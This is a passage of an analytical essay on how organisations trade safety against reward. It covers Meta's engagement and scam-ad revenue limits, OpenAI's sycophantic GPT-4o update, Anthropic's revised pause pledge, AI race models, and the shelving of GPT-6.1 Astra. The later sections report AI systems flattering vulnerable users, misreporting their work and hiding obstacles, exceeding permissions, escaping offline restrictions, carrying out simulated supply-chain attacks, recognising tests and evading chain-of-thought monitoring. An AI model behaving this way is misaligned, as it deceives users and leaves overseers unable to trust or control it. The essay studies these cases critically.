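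One answer is to base the outer limit on risks people already accept. HSE did this in part, by considering the death rates in Britain's more dangerous occupations. For the delivery robot, a city could start with the collision rate of human couriers on bicycles. This gives the group a reason for its number, but existing risks may be too high, and many harms from AI have no human equivalent.

### A declared weight on harm

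Another option is to show the whole curve but announce in advance that each unit of harm will count as, say, three. The official can still see how much reward safety takes away, and outsiders can repeat the calculation. Britain has used this principle for more than 75 years and has had suggested weights since the 1980s. It has mainly applied the principle to risks such as explosions and falls, where past accidents help analysts estimate the harm.

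The most serious weakness is that a weight only multiplies harm that someone has measured. EPA's analysis of the 2026 turbine rule gave no monetary value for better health, so a weight of three on health would have had no effect. For a new AI system, the harms that worry people most may have the least data. An official would need to assign them at least a provisional value or work out a break-even figure.

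A company can also cancel the weight by understating the harm. If it knows that the official will triple its estimate, it can report a third of the true figure. Cautious analysts can cause the opposite problem by raising their estimates to be safe, so that the official's weight adds the same caution a second time. It would help to have people with no stake in the result estimate the harm, and to publish their figure before anyone applies the weight.

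### A budget recorded before the price is revealed

The official could instead write down a provisional budget and an estimate of the harm per unit before seeing the frontier. They could still change the budget afterwards, but would have to explain why. The harm estimate is the more important part of the record because seeing the frontier gives the official no reason to revise it. They may have a good reason to revise the budget, since they could only guess at the right one beforehand.

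An official who records a harm of 10 and a budget of 1 can raise the budget to 2 after seeing the table without contradicting what they recorded. If they raise it to 4, they have to explain why they now think a collision does less harm, or admit that they want the extra reward. Recording the figures first doesn't prevent a weaker limit, but it lets an outsider tell a correction from a rationalisation.

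None of the regulators discussed here has tried this procedure. The ozone draft comes closest, because it is a public record that EPA had chosen 0.070 before the White House intervened. But EPA had published the costs eighteen months earlier, so it knew them when it chose.

Officials could also choose the figures they record strategically. An official who expects pressure to loosen the limit might record a very strict budget to leave room for a concession, as agencies may do before White House review. An official who wants a loose limit could record a low estimate of harm at the start. Independent harm estimates would make both tactics harder.

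The order of presentation can't help much if the decision-maker already knows how much performance a safety limit would sacrifice. A city official may know nothing about a robot's reward until the manufacturer shows the curve, but technology company executives usually have a good idea of how a safety limit would affect usage and revenue before anyone draws a curve.

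## Meta: engagement and revenue as limits on safety measures

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, makes nearly all its money from advertising, so it loses revenue when a safety measure makes people open its apps less often or turns away paying advertisers. Its staff often estimate this cost. Reporters have used leaked documents to trace two episodes in which executives considered it. The first, in 2020, was about posts that spread through long chains of shares, and the second, in 2024 and 2025, was about advertising by fraudsters.

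### Thirty points for a comment

In January 2018 Facebook (now Meta) changed how its News Feed ranked posts. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the change would encourage people to interact with friends and family, and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a September 2021 Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz, describes a second motive found in internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

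Facebook measured the success of the new ranking with a score called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

These weights favour posts that people argue about. Before the adjustments, a family photo with 60 likes scores 60, while a post that provokes ten long, angry comments scores 300. Publishers and politicians noticed, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. The ranking worked commercially. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved.

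One part of the ranking, called downstream MSI, promoted a post if the algorithm predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. Facebook's researchers had found that false and violent content was especially common among reshares. In early tests, the company's integrity team, which works on content quality and trustworthiness, reduced this boost for posts about civic matters and health, and less false content spread. Facebook adopted the change for those two categories in spring 2020.

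### The condition on a wider launch

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook remove the boost more widely. In a memo to colleagues in April 2020, she reported that he didn't think they could "go broad" but was open to testing the idea. She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

The memo is Stepanov's account of the meeting, and it doesn't define "material". It describes a condition for launching, not a reaction to a measured loss. Before anybody had tested the wider change, Zuckerberg apparently set a limit on how much engagement the company would give up. This is good evidence that he put engagement ahead of a further reduction in false content, but weaker evidence that seeing a number changed his mind.

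The measured loss in performance also depended partly on how MSI is calculated. MSI counts comments and reshares, so a measure that slows the spread of reshared posts will tend to lower it whether or not users are worse off. Suppose the measure replaces a false story that attracts ten commented reshares with a photo that gets 100 likes. The score falls from 300 to 100 even if every user prefers the photo. Facebook had reason to suspect that MSI might not reflect what users wanted, because its surveys in the summer of 2018 found that many users thought their feeds had got worse.

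In August 2021 Facebook partly reversed course, announcing that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects like politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. In the meantime, critics had attacked the company over how election protesters used Facebook before the riot at the US Capitol. Facebook may therefore have raised its estimate of the harm while the engagement it would lose by acting stayed the same.

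Andy Stone, a company spokesman, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that research showed they had been growing for decades. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook for political polarisation, but it doesn't address whether removing the boost would have reduced false content. The early tests suggest it would have.

### A demotion weak enough to lose no visits

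The clearest case of Facebook weakening a measure after seeing that it reduced use comes from another set of experiments that year. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, describe how Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. A team trained an algorithm to predict which posts people would call bad and show those posts less prominently. The algorithm worked, but people opened Facebook less often. The team wrote in a summary that the results were good except for this drop, "which motivated us to try a different approach". A second version demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. It left a greater number of objectionable posts in people's feeds, but visits didn't fall, and Facebook approved it.

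The engineers had compared two versions of the measure and chosen the weaker one, which did not reduce visits. They did so before any executive had to refuse the stronger version, much as American agencies avoid drafting rules that they expect the White House to reject. If nobody had measured the effect on visits, the team would probably have proposed the stronger version. But executives watched visits closely and might have withdrawn the measure once they noticed the drop.

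Joe Osborne, another spokesman, said that Facebook never changed the News Feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent. His statement is compatible with the experiment, because that effect can be decisive without being the only consideration. He also said that the people talking to the reporters had no authority over decisions.

### Banning an advertiser at 95% certainty

The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints articles from late 2025 based on a second set of Meta documents. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but declined to give it.

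Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. According to Reuters, the company banned an advertiser only if this estimate was at least 95%. If the estimates are accurate, about ninety of every hundred advertisers with an estimate of 90% are committing fraud, and all hundred could keep advertising.

A simple calculation shows what this threshold assumes. Let p be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, h the harm that a ban would prevent if so, and b the loss from banning an honest business by mistake. A ban is worthwhile if

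p × h > (1 − p) × b

At a threshold of 95%, the two sides are equal when b is 19 times h, so banning nobody below 95% makes sense only if a mistaken ban is at least 19 times as bad as letting a fraudster carry on. That is hard to believe for investment scams that take people's savings, although a mistaken ban can ruin a small business that depends on Facebook for customers.

Meta also had a measure between a ban and doing nothing, which makes the threshold less extreme than it looks. From 2024, it made suspected fraudsters below the threshold pay more to win its auctions for ad space. These "penalty bids" were meant to make scams less profitable. In a made-up example, a fraudster who used to buy 1,000 showings at 1 cent each now buys 600 at 1.5 cents. Users see 40% fewer of the fraudster's ads, while Meta's income from that advertiser drops only from $10 to $9, and it can sell the other 400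 showings to someone else. Stone said that in tests, scam reports fell and total advertising revenue fell slightly.

Penalty bids, like the collision fines in OpenAI's self-driving example, don't guarantee any particular level of safety, because scammers can keep advertising if their scams are profitable enough to cover the penalty. Meta also collects the penalty, so it earns more from each scam ad that remains.

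### The ceiling of 0.15%

Reuters reported that in the first half of 2025, Meta did not let the team that vetted suspicious advertisers take action that could cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The limit included revenue lost from blocking scams and from mistakenly blocking honest advertisements. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

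According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk. An allowance of $135 million is about 4% of that. But the team could have removed more than 4% of these ads, because Meta can sell the empty space to the next bidder. If the replacements paid 80% as much, Meta would lose 20 cents for each dollar of scam advertising removed, and the allowance would cover the removal of about 19% of these ads.

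Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. If so, it was a forecast of how much revenue the planned enforcement would lose, and the team was free to exceed it. The manager's talk of guardrails suggests a limit, though a cautious manager can treat a forecast as a rule without being told to. Records of what happened when a measure threatened to exceed 0.15% would help settle the dispute, and they would support Meta's account if they showed that the team went ahead.

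Meta also had targets for reducing the harm. After a meeting with Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. These targets look more like a safety budget, but the share can fall even if fraud doesn't. If total revenue grew by 20% and scam revenue stayed the same, the share would drop from 10.1% to 8.4%.

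### Capping harm and capping the price of safety

Whereas a safety budget caps the harm and lets the reward fall, a revenue ceiling caps the lost reward and lets the harm settle wherever it will. With J for reward and H for harm as before, and J₀ for the reward with no safety measures, the two problems are:

Safety budget: maximise J, subject to H ≤ d

Revenue ceiling: minimise H, subject to J₀ − J ≤ c

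A cap on collisions and a ceiling on lost reward can produce the same result as long as the frontier doesn't change. The delivery robot earns a reward of 92 with no effective limit and 86 with four collisions, so a cap of four collisions and a ceiling of 6 units on lost reward both lead to four collisions. When conditions change, the two limits lead to different results. The table shows what happens if busier streets double the collisions at every level of reward, or if better sensors halve them.

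| Conditions | Result with a cap of 4 collisions | Result with a ceiling of 6 on lost reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original streets | 4 collisions, reward 86 | 4 collisions, reward 86 |
| Busier streets | 4 collisions, reward 75 | 8 collisions, reward 86 |
| Better sensors | 4 collisions, reward 92 | 2 collisions, reward 86 |

When streets get busier, the ceiling lets collisions double, even though nobody has decided that pedestrians matter less. When sensors improve, the ceiling is safer than the cap, because the improvement goes into preventing collisions, while the cap lets the operator use it to earn more reward. Which rule protects people better therefore depends on whether the danger is growing faster than the means of controlling it. Online fraud in these years looked like the case of busier streets, because organised gangs were using AI tools to produce advertisements and cryptocurrency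 to collect the money.

A ceiling on lost revenue also changes which fraudsters a team pursues. Banning an honest business by mistake uses up some of the permitted loss without preventing harm, so the team has reason to act only when it is almost certain of fraud. The 95% threshold and the 0.15% ceiling that Reuters reported would therefore reinforce each other.

### A crackdown in China and a law in Taiwan

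The second set of documents includes a case in which Meta tightened enforcement and then relaxed it. Chinese companies are allowed to advertise to foreigners on Meta's apps, and they spent more than $18 billion doing so in 2024. Meta calculated that 19% of this came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Then, according to a document from late 2024, the team was "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

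Ten percentage points of Chinese revenue is about $1.8 billion a year, or 1.1% of Meta's total revenue in 2024. If Meta couldn't replace that income, the crackdown cost it about seven times the share of revenue that the later ceiling allowed. Stone said the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including China. Reuters couldn't establish exactly what Zuckerberg had done.

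Staff wrote down their reasons more plainly in a smaller case. In May 2025 they found 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had produced $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled most of that spending. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high", and the enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts worth $2.8 million a month. Stone said that these numbers weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

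Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters article, reports that Meta estimated it would cost about $2 billion to verify every advertiser's identity worldwide. Blocking unverified advertisers could also lose it up to 4.8% of revenue, or roughly $7.9 billion a year. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Taiwan then threatened a fine of $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit there, and Meta complied.

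So executives who knew the price of a safety measure adopted it when refusing became more expensive. This suggests they were comparing sums of money, and counts against the idea that seeing lost revenue outweighs everything else. The delivery robot's operator would likewise choose a tighter limit if a fine made the operator pay for the harm.

Meta's tests found that verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it. But Meta's algorithms then showed the blocked ads to people in other countries, and the company recovered much of the lost revenue. Verification was cheap for Meta partly because it moved the harm to those countries. A regulator who looked only at Taiwan would underestimate both the cost of worldwide verification and the need for it.

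### What regulators and courts added in 2026

The Reuters articles prompted several lawsuits. Engadget's *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads* lists three from 2026, by the Consumer Federation of America in April, Santa Clara County in May and Rhode Island in October. In The Stanford Daily's *‘A battle worth fighting’* (2026), a lawyer for the county argues that Meta limited its fraud prevention "while expressly basing those decisions" on the effect on revenue. The suits do not independently confirm this. *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms* (Lennett, 2026) notes that the Consumer Federation took much of its case, including the 0.15% limit, from Reuters. The suits could still produce new evidence if Meta has to hand over complete records.

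Two earlier cases about Facebook ads for a fraudulent share scheme were decided on other questions. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026) explains that in March 2026 a court refused to dismiss one of them under the law that shields websites from liability for users' posts, because Meta's AI tools had allegedly written part of the ads. In the other case, the court accepted Meta's defence. The first case later failed too, because federal securities law took precedence.

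The European Commission examined the harm itself, and on 3 December 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta had named scam advertising as a risk in each of its first four annual assessments, and that the risk had stayed largely the same. The Commission can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, which would be $9.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. That is close to the highest first-year cost of worldwide verification and about ten times the penalties Meta had expected. Stone replied, "We flat out reject this."

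He said that Meta had removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, and had earlier said that user reports of scam ads fell by 58% in 18 months. Removals also rise when fraudsters post more ads, though, and users may file fewer reports because they have given up on reporting. According to a 2023 document, Meta ignored or wrongly rejected an estimated 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages, and the Commission found that users lacked adequate tools for reporting ads. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* adds that outsiders can't check the trend directly because no platform publishes how common scams are on it. If fraud did fall as much as user reports did, the revenue ceiling was less of an obstacle than it seems.

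Japanese regulators tried to check by searching Meta's public library of advertisements. According to Interaksyon, Meta's staff worked out which words the searchers used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found, so that such ads would be "not findable". Stone replied that deleting an ad from the library also removes it from Meta's apps. That reduces harm, but it biases the sample, because the ads regulators look for disappear faster than the rest. A regulator who wanted to cap the harm would need a random sample of the ads users see.

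Meta has moved towards verifying its advertisers, a measure it once rejected. It reportedly earned 55% of its advertising revenue from verified sources in 2024, and IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew* reports a target of 90% from verified advertisers by the end of 2026. New laws, lawsuits and bad publicity all came in the same period, so it is hard to tell which of them led to the change.

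### Would executives have refused without a number?

The leaked documents can establish that revenue sometimes decided whether Meta adopted a safety measure, but not how often. Someone who leaks documents to expose a company is likely to choose those in which it put revenue ahead of safety. For every measure that Meta refused because of revenue, it may have approved several despite a loss, and nobody had a reason to leak the documents about those. Meta itself calls the leaked documents a "selective view". Even these include managers congratulating staff on reducing scams, and Meta went ahead with penalty bids although they slightly reduced revenue.

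Weak enforcement also didn't require a visible price. In 2022, well before the reported ceiling, Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and invested little in detecting them. Some proposals may also have failed for political reasons. Two people told Roose and colleagues that policy executives vetoed a plan to notify users who had interacted with false news, because the notices would have gone disproportionately to people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, denied this and said the tool hadn't worked as well as hoped.

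Uncertainty about engagement didn't always lead to weak measures either. After the 2020 election, Zuckerberg agreed to give reliable news publishers much more prominence, although it was unclear how this would affect the time people spent on Facebook. But he made the decision in an emergency, and Rosen said the company had never planned to keep the change.

A company could separate the effect of seeing a revenue forecast from the effect of caring about revenue by randomly removing the forecast from half of its safety proposals, while keeping the estimate of harm in all of them. Executives whose bonuses depend on revenue and reviewers whose pay doesn't would both judge every proposal. If caring about revenue explains the refusals, the executives should approve fewer proposals than the reviewers even without a forecast. If seeing the forecast has its own effect, approval rates should differ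 between proposals with and without it.

The company should also ask everyone to guess beforehand how much engagement or revenue each measure would lose. People who use the forecast as information should become more willing to approve measures with a smaller forecast loss than they guessed, and less willing to approve measures with a larger one. If approvals fell even for measures with a smaller loss than people guessed, showing the forecast would itself be weakening safety.

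Meta constantly runs experiments on its users, so the method would be familiar, but the company faces lawsuits over what its staff wrote about revenue and has little reason to create more such records. Researchers with access to its files could instead compare past proposals that included a revenue forecast with those that didn't. That comparison would be less reliable, because staff probably forecast the revenue effect more often for measures they already expect to be expensive.

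## Release decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025–2026

No public record shows OpenAI or Anthropic using a formal reward–cost frontier to decide whether to release a model. But both companies had some idea of what they would give up by being cautious. OpenAI could see that test users liked an update to ChatGPT, and both companies could see how close their competitors were. The published accounts of these decisions don't mention a ceiling on lost revenue like the one Reuters reported at Meta.

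### A popular update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, which AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

In the last stage of training, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with a reward that weights and combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

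An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a bad business idea. A candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 3 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the candid answer. If the thumbs signal gets 40% of the weight, the candid answer scores 6.0 overall and the flattering one 6.6, so training favours the flattering answer even though the main signal's scores are the same.

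Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. However, some of the experts who chat with each new model before its release said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process.

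OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI had a number for the gain from launching the update but none for the harm. The number was also misleading, because OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them, and the flattery will appear as an improvement in a test based on their ratings. The test results made the update look more attractive and the testers' doubts look unfounded.

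The executives didn't know what the harm was, so they weren't knowingly putting popularity ahead of it. They might also have launched the update without the A/B results, since the other tests looked good and OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle. But by OpenAI's account, users' reactions decided the launch, which makes this unusually direct evidence that a favourable number can outweigh a warning that has no number attached.

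Engagement's contribution is harder to judge. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but it hasn't published the figures for this update, so outsiders can't tell whether people used the flattering version more often or how much that influenced the release decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight. That should help if people tire of flattery, but it would help less with users who come to depend on a flattering chatbot and stay satisfied for months.

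### The rollback and the new rule

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the user reports. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and could hear radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even rare responses like this could have reached many vulnerable people. Once OpenAI could see the harm, it withdrew the update despite its popularity with test users.

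OpenAI also committed to treating deception, hallucination (stating false things as fact), unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered harm by malicious users, such as someone trying to build a weapon. Tests for problems like deception had mainly been used to track progress.

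On paper this limit is stricter, and it partly corrects the imbalance between a measured gain and an unmeasured harm, but it doesn't define how much sycophancy is too much. Georgetown Law points out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed what threshold the April update had to meet or who authorised its release, and that outsiders couldn't check whether the company had made the changes it promised.

Georgetown Law also suggests a cause largely unrelated to test results. OpenAI had lost many of its safety researchers over the previous year, and the Financial Times reported two weeks before the launch that the company had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. A better-staffed team might have noticed the sycophancy regardless of user feedback. But Georgetown Law doesn't show that the cuts affected this update, and competition could have caused both the cuts and the readiness to trust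 a popular result.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic set out in advance the safeguards it would need for increasingly capable models, and promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

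The old rule depended only on Anthropic's own models and safeguards. The new rule also depends on how well Anthropic's competitors are doing, so the same model with the same weak safeguards could lead to a pause in one year but not in another.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told TIME that he found the change understandable but worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever causing alarm. Another objection is that the new condition removes the pause in a close race, when no company has a significant lead and the temptation to take risks is greatest.

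Anthropic already knew in 2023 that a pause would put it behind, so that knowledge can't explain the change by itself. The chance that its pledge would force a pause had probably risen. Suppose a pause would cost a company $1 billion. If there is a 2% chance that the pledge will force a pause, the expected cost is $20 million. If more capable models raise the chance to 50%, the expected cost is $500 million. The company could then abandon the pledge even though its estimates of the harm and of the cost of a pause haven't changed.

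Anthropic's argument also has two parts that are easy to confuse. Under competition, a company that pauses loses customers and influence. Competition also reduces the benefit of pausing, because a competitor may soon release an equally dangerous model anyway. The second part would give even a company that cares only about safety less reason to pause.

Industry leaders' call for slower AI development doesn't show which explanation is right. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both joined that call in September 2026, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Amodei's participation fits the claim that pausing alone achieves too little, but it fits the commercial explanation equally well, because a company that slows down along with its competitors doesn't fall behind them.

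### How a competitor makes a weaker budget worth more

The delivery robot example shows how competition changes the choice of budget. Suppose two manufacturers have the same reward–cost frontier, and each pays 10 units for every collision its own robots cause. Without competition, both would choose a budget of 2. Now a city offers an extra contract worth 30 units to the manufacturer whose robot earns the higher reward, and splits it if they tie. The table shows one manufacturer's net value.

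| Its own budget | Competitor chooses 2 | Competitor chooses 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 55 |
| 4 | 76 | 61 |

Each manufacturer does better with a budget of 4, whichever budget its competitor chooses. Both therefore choose 4 and get 61 each, although they would each get 70 if both stayed at 2. The frontier and the harm per collision are the same as before, and neither manufacturer has made a mistake. The contract just makes the extra reward at the looser budget worth more. If the contract were worth less than 18, it wouldn't make up for the extra collisions, and both would stay at 2.

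*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a more extreme race, in which two players compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. The first to deploy AGI wins nearly everything, and the other gets almost nothing. Deployment may cause a catastrophe, which would harm both players equally no matter who caused it. Each player also assumes that the other is already racing.

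Tan's model runs in continuous time, but a single decision is enough to show its main result. Let V be the value of winning, I the investment needed to deploy, S the value of coming second, p the probability of catastrophe and D the harm it does to each player. The expected payoffs are:

Deploying first: V − I − pD

Coming second: S − pD

Both lines contain pD, so pD doesn't affect which is larger. A player prefers to deploy first whenever V − I is greater than S, however bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose V is 100, I is 20, S is 0, p is 10% and D is 1,000. The expected payoff is −20 for deploying first and −100 for coming second, so both players race, even though both would get 0 if neither deployed. If D doubles, the payoffs fall to −120 and −200, and deploying first is still better by 80.

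Players deploy at an expected loss under conditions that Tan calls the "suicide region". When S is 0, the region covers every prize between I and I + pD, so it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. In such a race, a better estimate of the harm wouldn't lead any player to tighten its safety budget. Tan finds that the region disappears if whoever deploys is liable for 2D, the total harm to both players, or if the winner has to share enough of the prize.

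The result depends heavily on the assumption that the risk is the same whoever deploys first. If a player's own deployment has a probability p of causing a catastrophe and the competitor's has a probability q, the advantage of going first becomes

(V − I − S) + (q − p) × D

The size of the harm now affects the decision, because a player who thinks the competitor is more reckless has a stronger reason to race when the catastrophe would be worse. With p at 10%, q at 15% and D at 1,000, the advantage of going first rises from 80 to 130. Anthropic's argument about less careful developers has this structure. The argument could be correct for one company, but every company can believe it is the careful one, and they can't all be right.

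The assumption that the players are already racing also matters. In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which Tan discusses, the players choose whether to start racing, and mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that this no longer holds once the race has started, and predicts that smaller disasters would not slow it down either.

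The market for AI models in 2026 was competitive but not winner-takes-all. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists flagship models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days of each other, with Anthropic's and OpenAI's at the same price. A company that released its model a few weeks late could still sell it. Tan models a single decisive deployment, which may describe a future race better than these releases. The robots competing for a contract are a closer match for an ordinary product launch.

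### GPT-6.1 Astra stays in the laboratory

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. The model was an agent that could carry out long tasks by itself using other software. In OpenAI's tests, it deceived people more often than the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and went beyond what it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

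According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was better at avoiding "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one less likely to act without permission. Jain told reporters, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

An agent that has to update a company's database might find that its password doesn't work. A lazy agent would stop, but a persistent one might search the company's files, find an administrator's password and use that instead. The same willingness to get around obstacles that lets it finish the task also leads it to ignore a limit.

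This decision comes closest of these to a choice on a reward–cost frontier, with completed tasks as the reward and unauthorised actions as the harm. But OpenAI hasn't published the test results, so outsiders can't plot the curve. It is also unclear whether OpenAI was on the true frontier. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to investigate why the model had got worse and to keep refining it, which suggests that it hoped to get persistence with less harm.

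The decision is evidence against the idea that decision-makers always choose to avoid a visible commercial loss. The strength of that evidence depends on the size of the loss, for which OpenAI hasn't given a figure. OpenAI still had something new to sell, because the day after announcing the decision it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" at one-fifth of Astra's standard prices for developers. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than they would have for an October launch. In September, though, OpenAI may not have expected the delay to be so short.

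Releasing the model could also have been expensive. Businesses have good reason to avoid an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI was already under scrutiny because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and interfered with government websites. If its executives expected another incident to drive away customers or bring in regulators, shelving the model may have been more profitable than releasing it.

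OpenAI also stopped work on other models that month. On 20 September, an agent in training got around restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes, and staff ended the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models, along with tests and other uses in which they operated tools. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. Contrary to what Tan predicts for the final race, a small incident did slow OpenAI down, but only briefly.

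### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

The tests that justified shelving GPT-6.1 compared it with GPT-6 Astra, and researchers disagreed about how safe GPT-6 Astra was. OpenAI described it as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. The British government's AI Security Institute tested both models for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have realised it was in a simulation, so the figures don't predict how often it would carry out such attacks in practice. They still suggest that being no worse than GPT-6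 Astra is a doubtful standard for its successors.

GPT-6.2 Astra roughly met that standard, with one relevant exception. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's summary that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Inaccurate reports were one reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI evidently considered the problem important enough to disclose, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published on release day, has a section called "Blocker Deception".

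OpenAI may have released GPT-6.2 because the model's reports were much more accurate than GPT-6.1's, even if slightly worse than GPT-6's. It may also have accepted a lower standard to get a flagship on sale. Anthropic had released a new flagship eight days earlier and was about to hold its first public sale of shares. The timing is consistent with commercial pressure, but also with OpenAI simply having finished fixing the model. Comparing GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests would help settle this, and OpenAI has the results or could produce them.

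Even that comparison could be misleading. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will appear less harmful in testing than it is in use. As thezvi argues, similar scores may then mean safety has got worse.

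OpenAI accepted some loss of usefulness in another area. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that the new models have stricter safeguards against hacking, which the company warned could interfere with some legitimate security research. OpenAI also made the models more cautious about high-risk requests after finding that they were easier to trick into giving forbidden answers. It tightened these limits on misuse in the same release in which it accepted less complete reports from the model.

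### Measured harm, thresholds and the power to stop

The table compares the four decisions.

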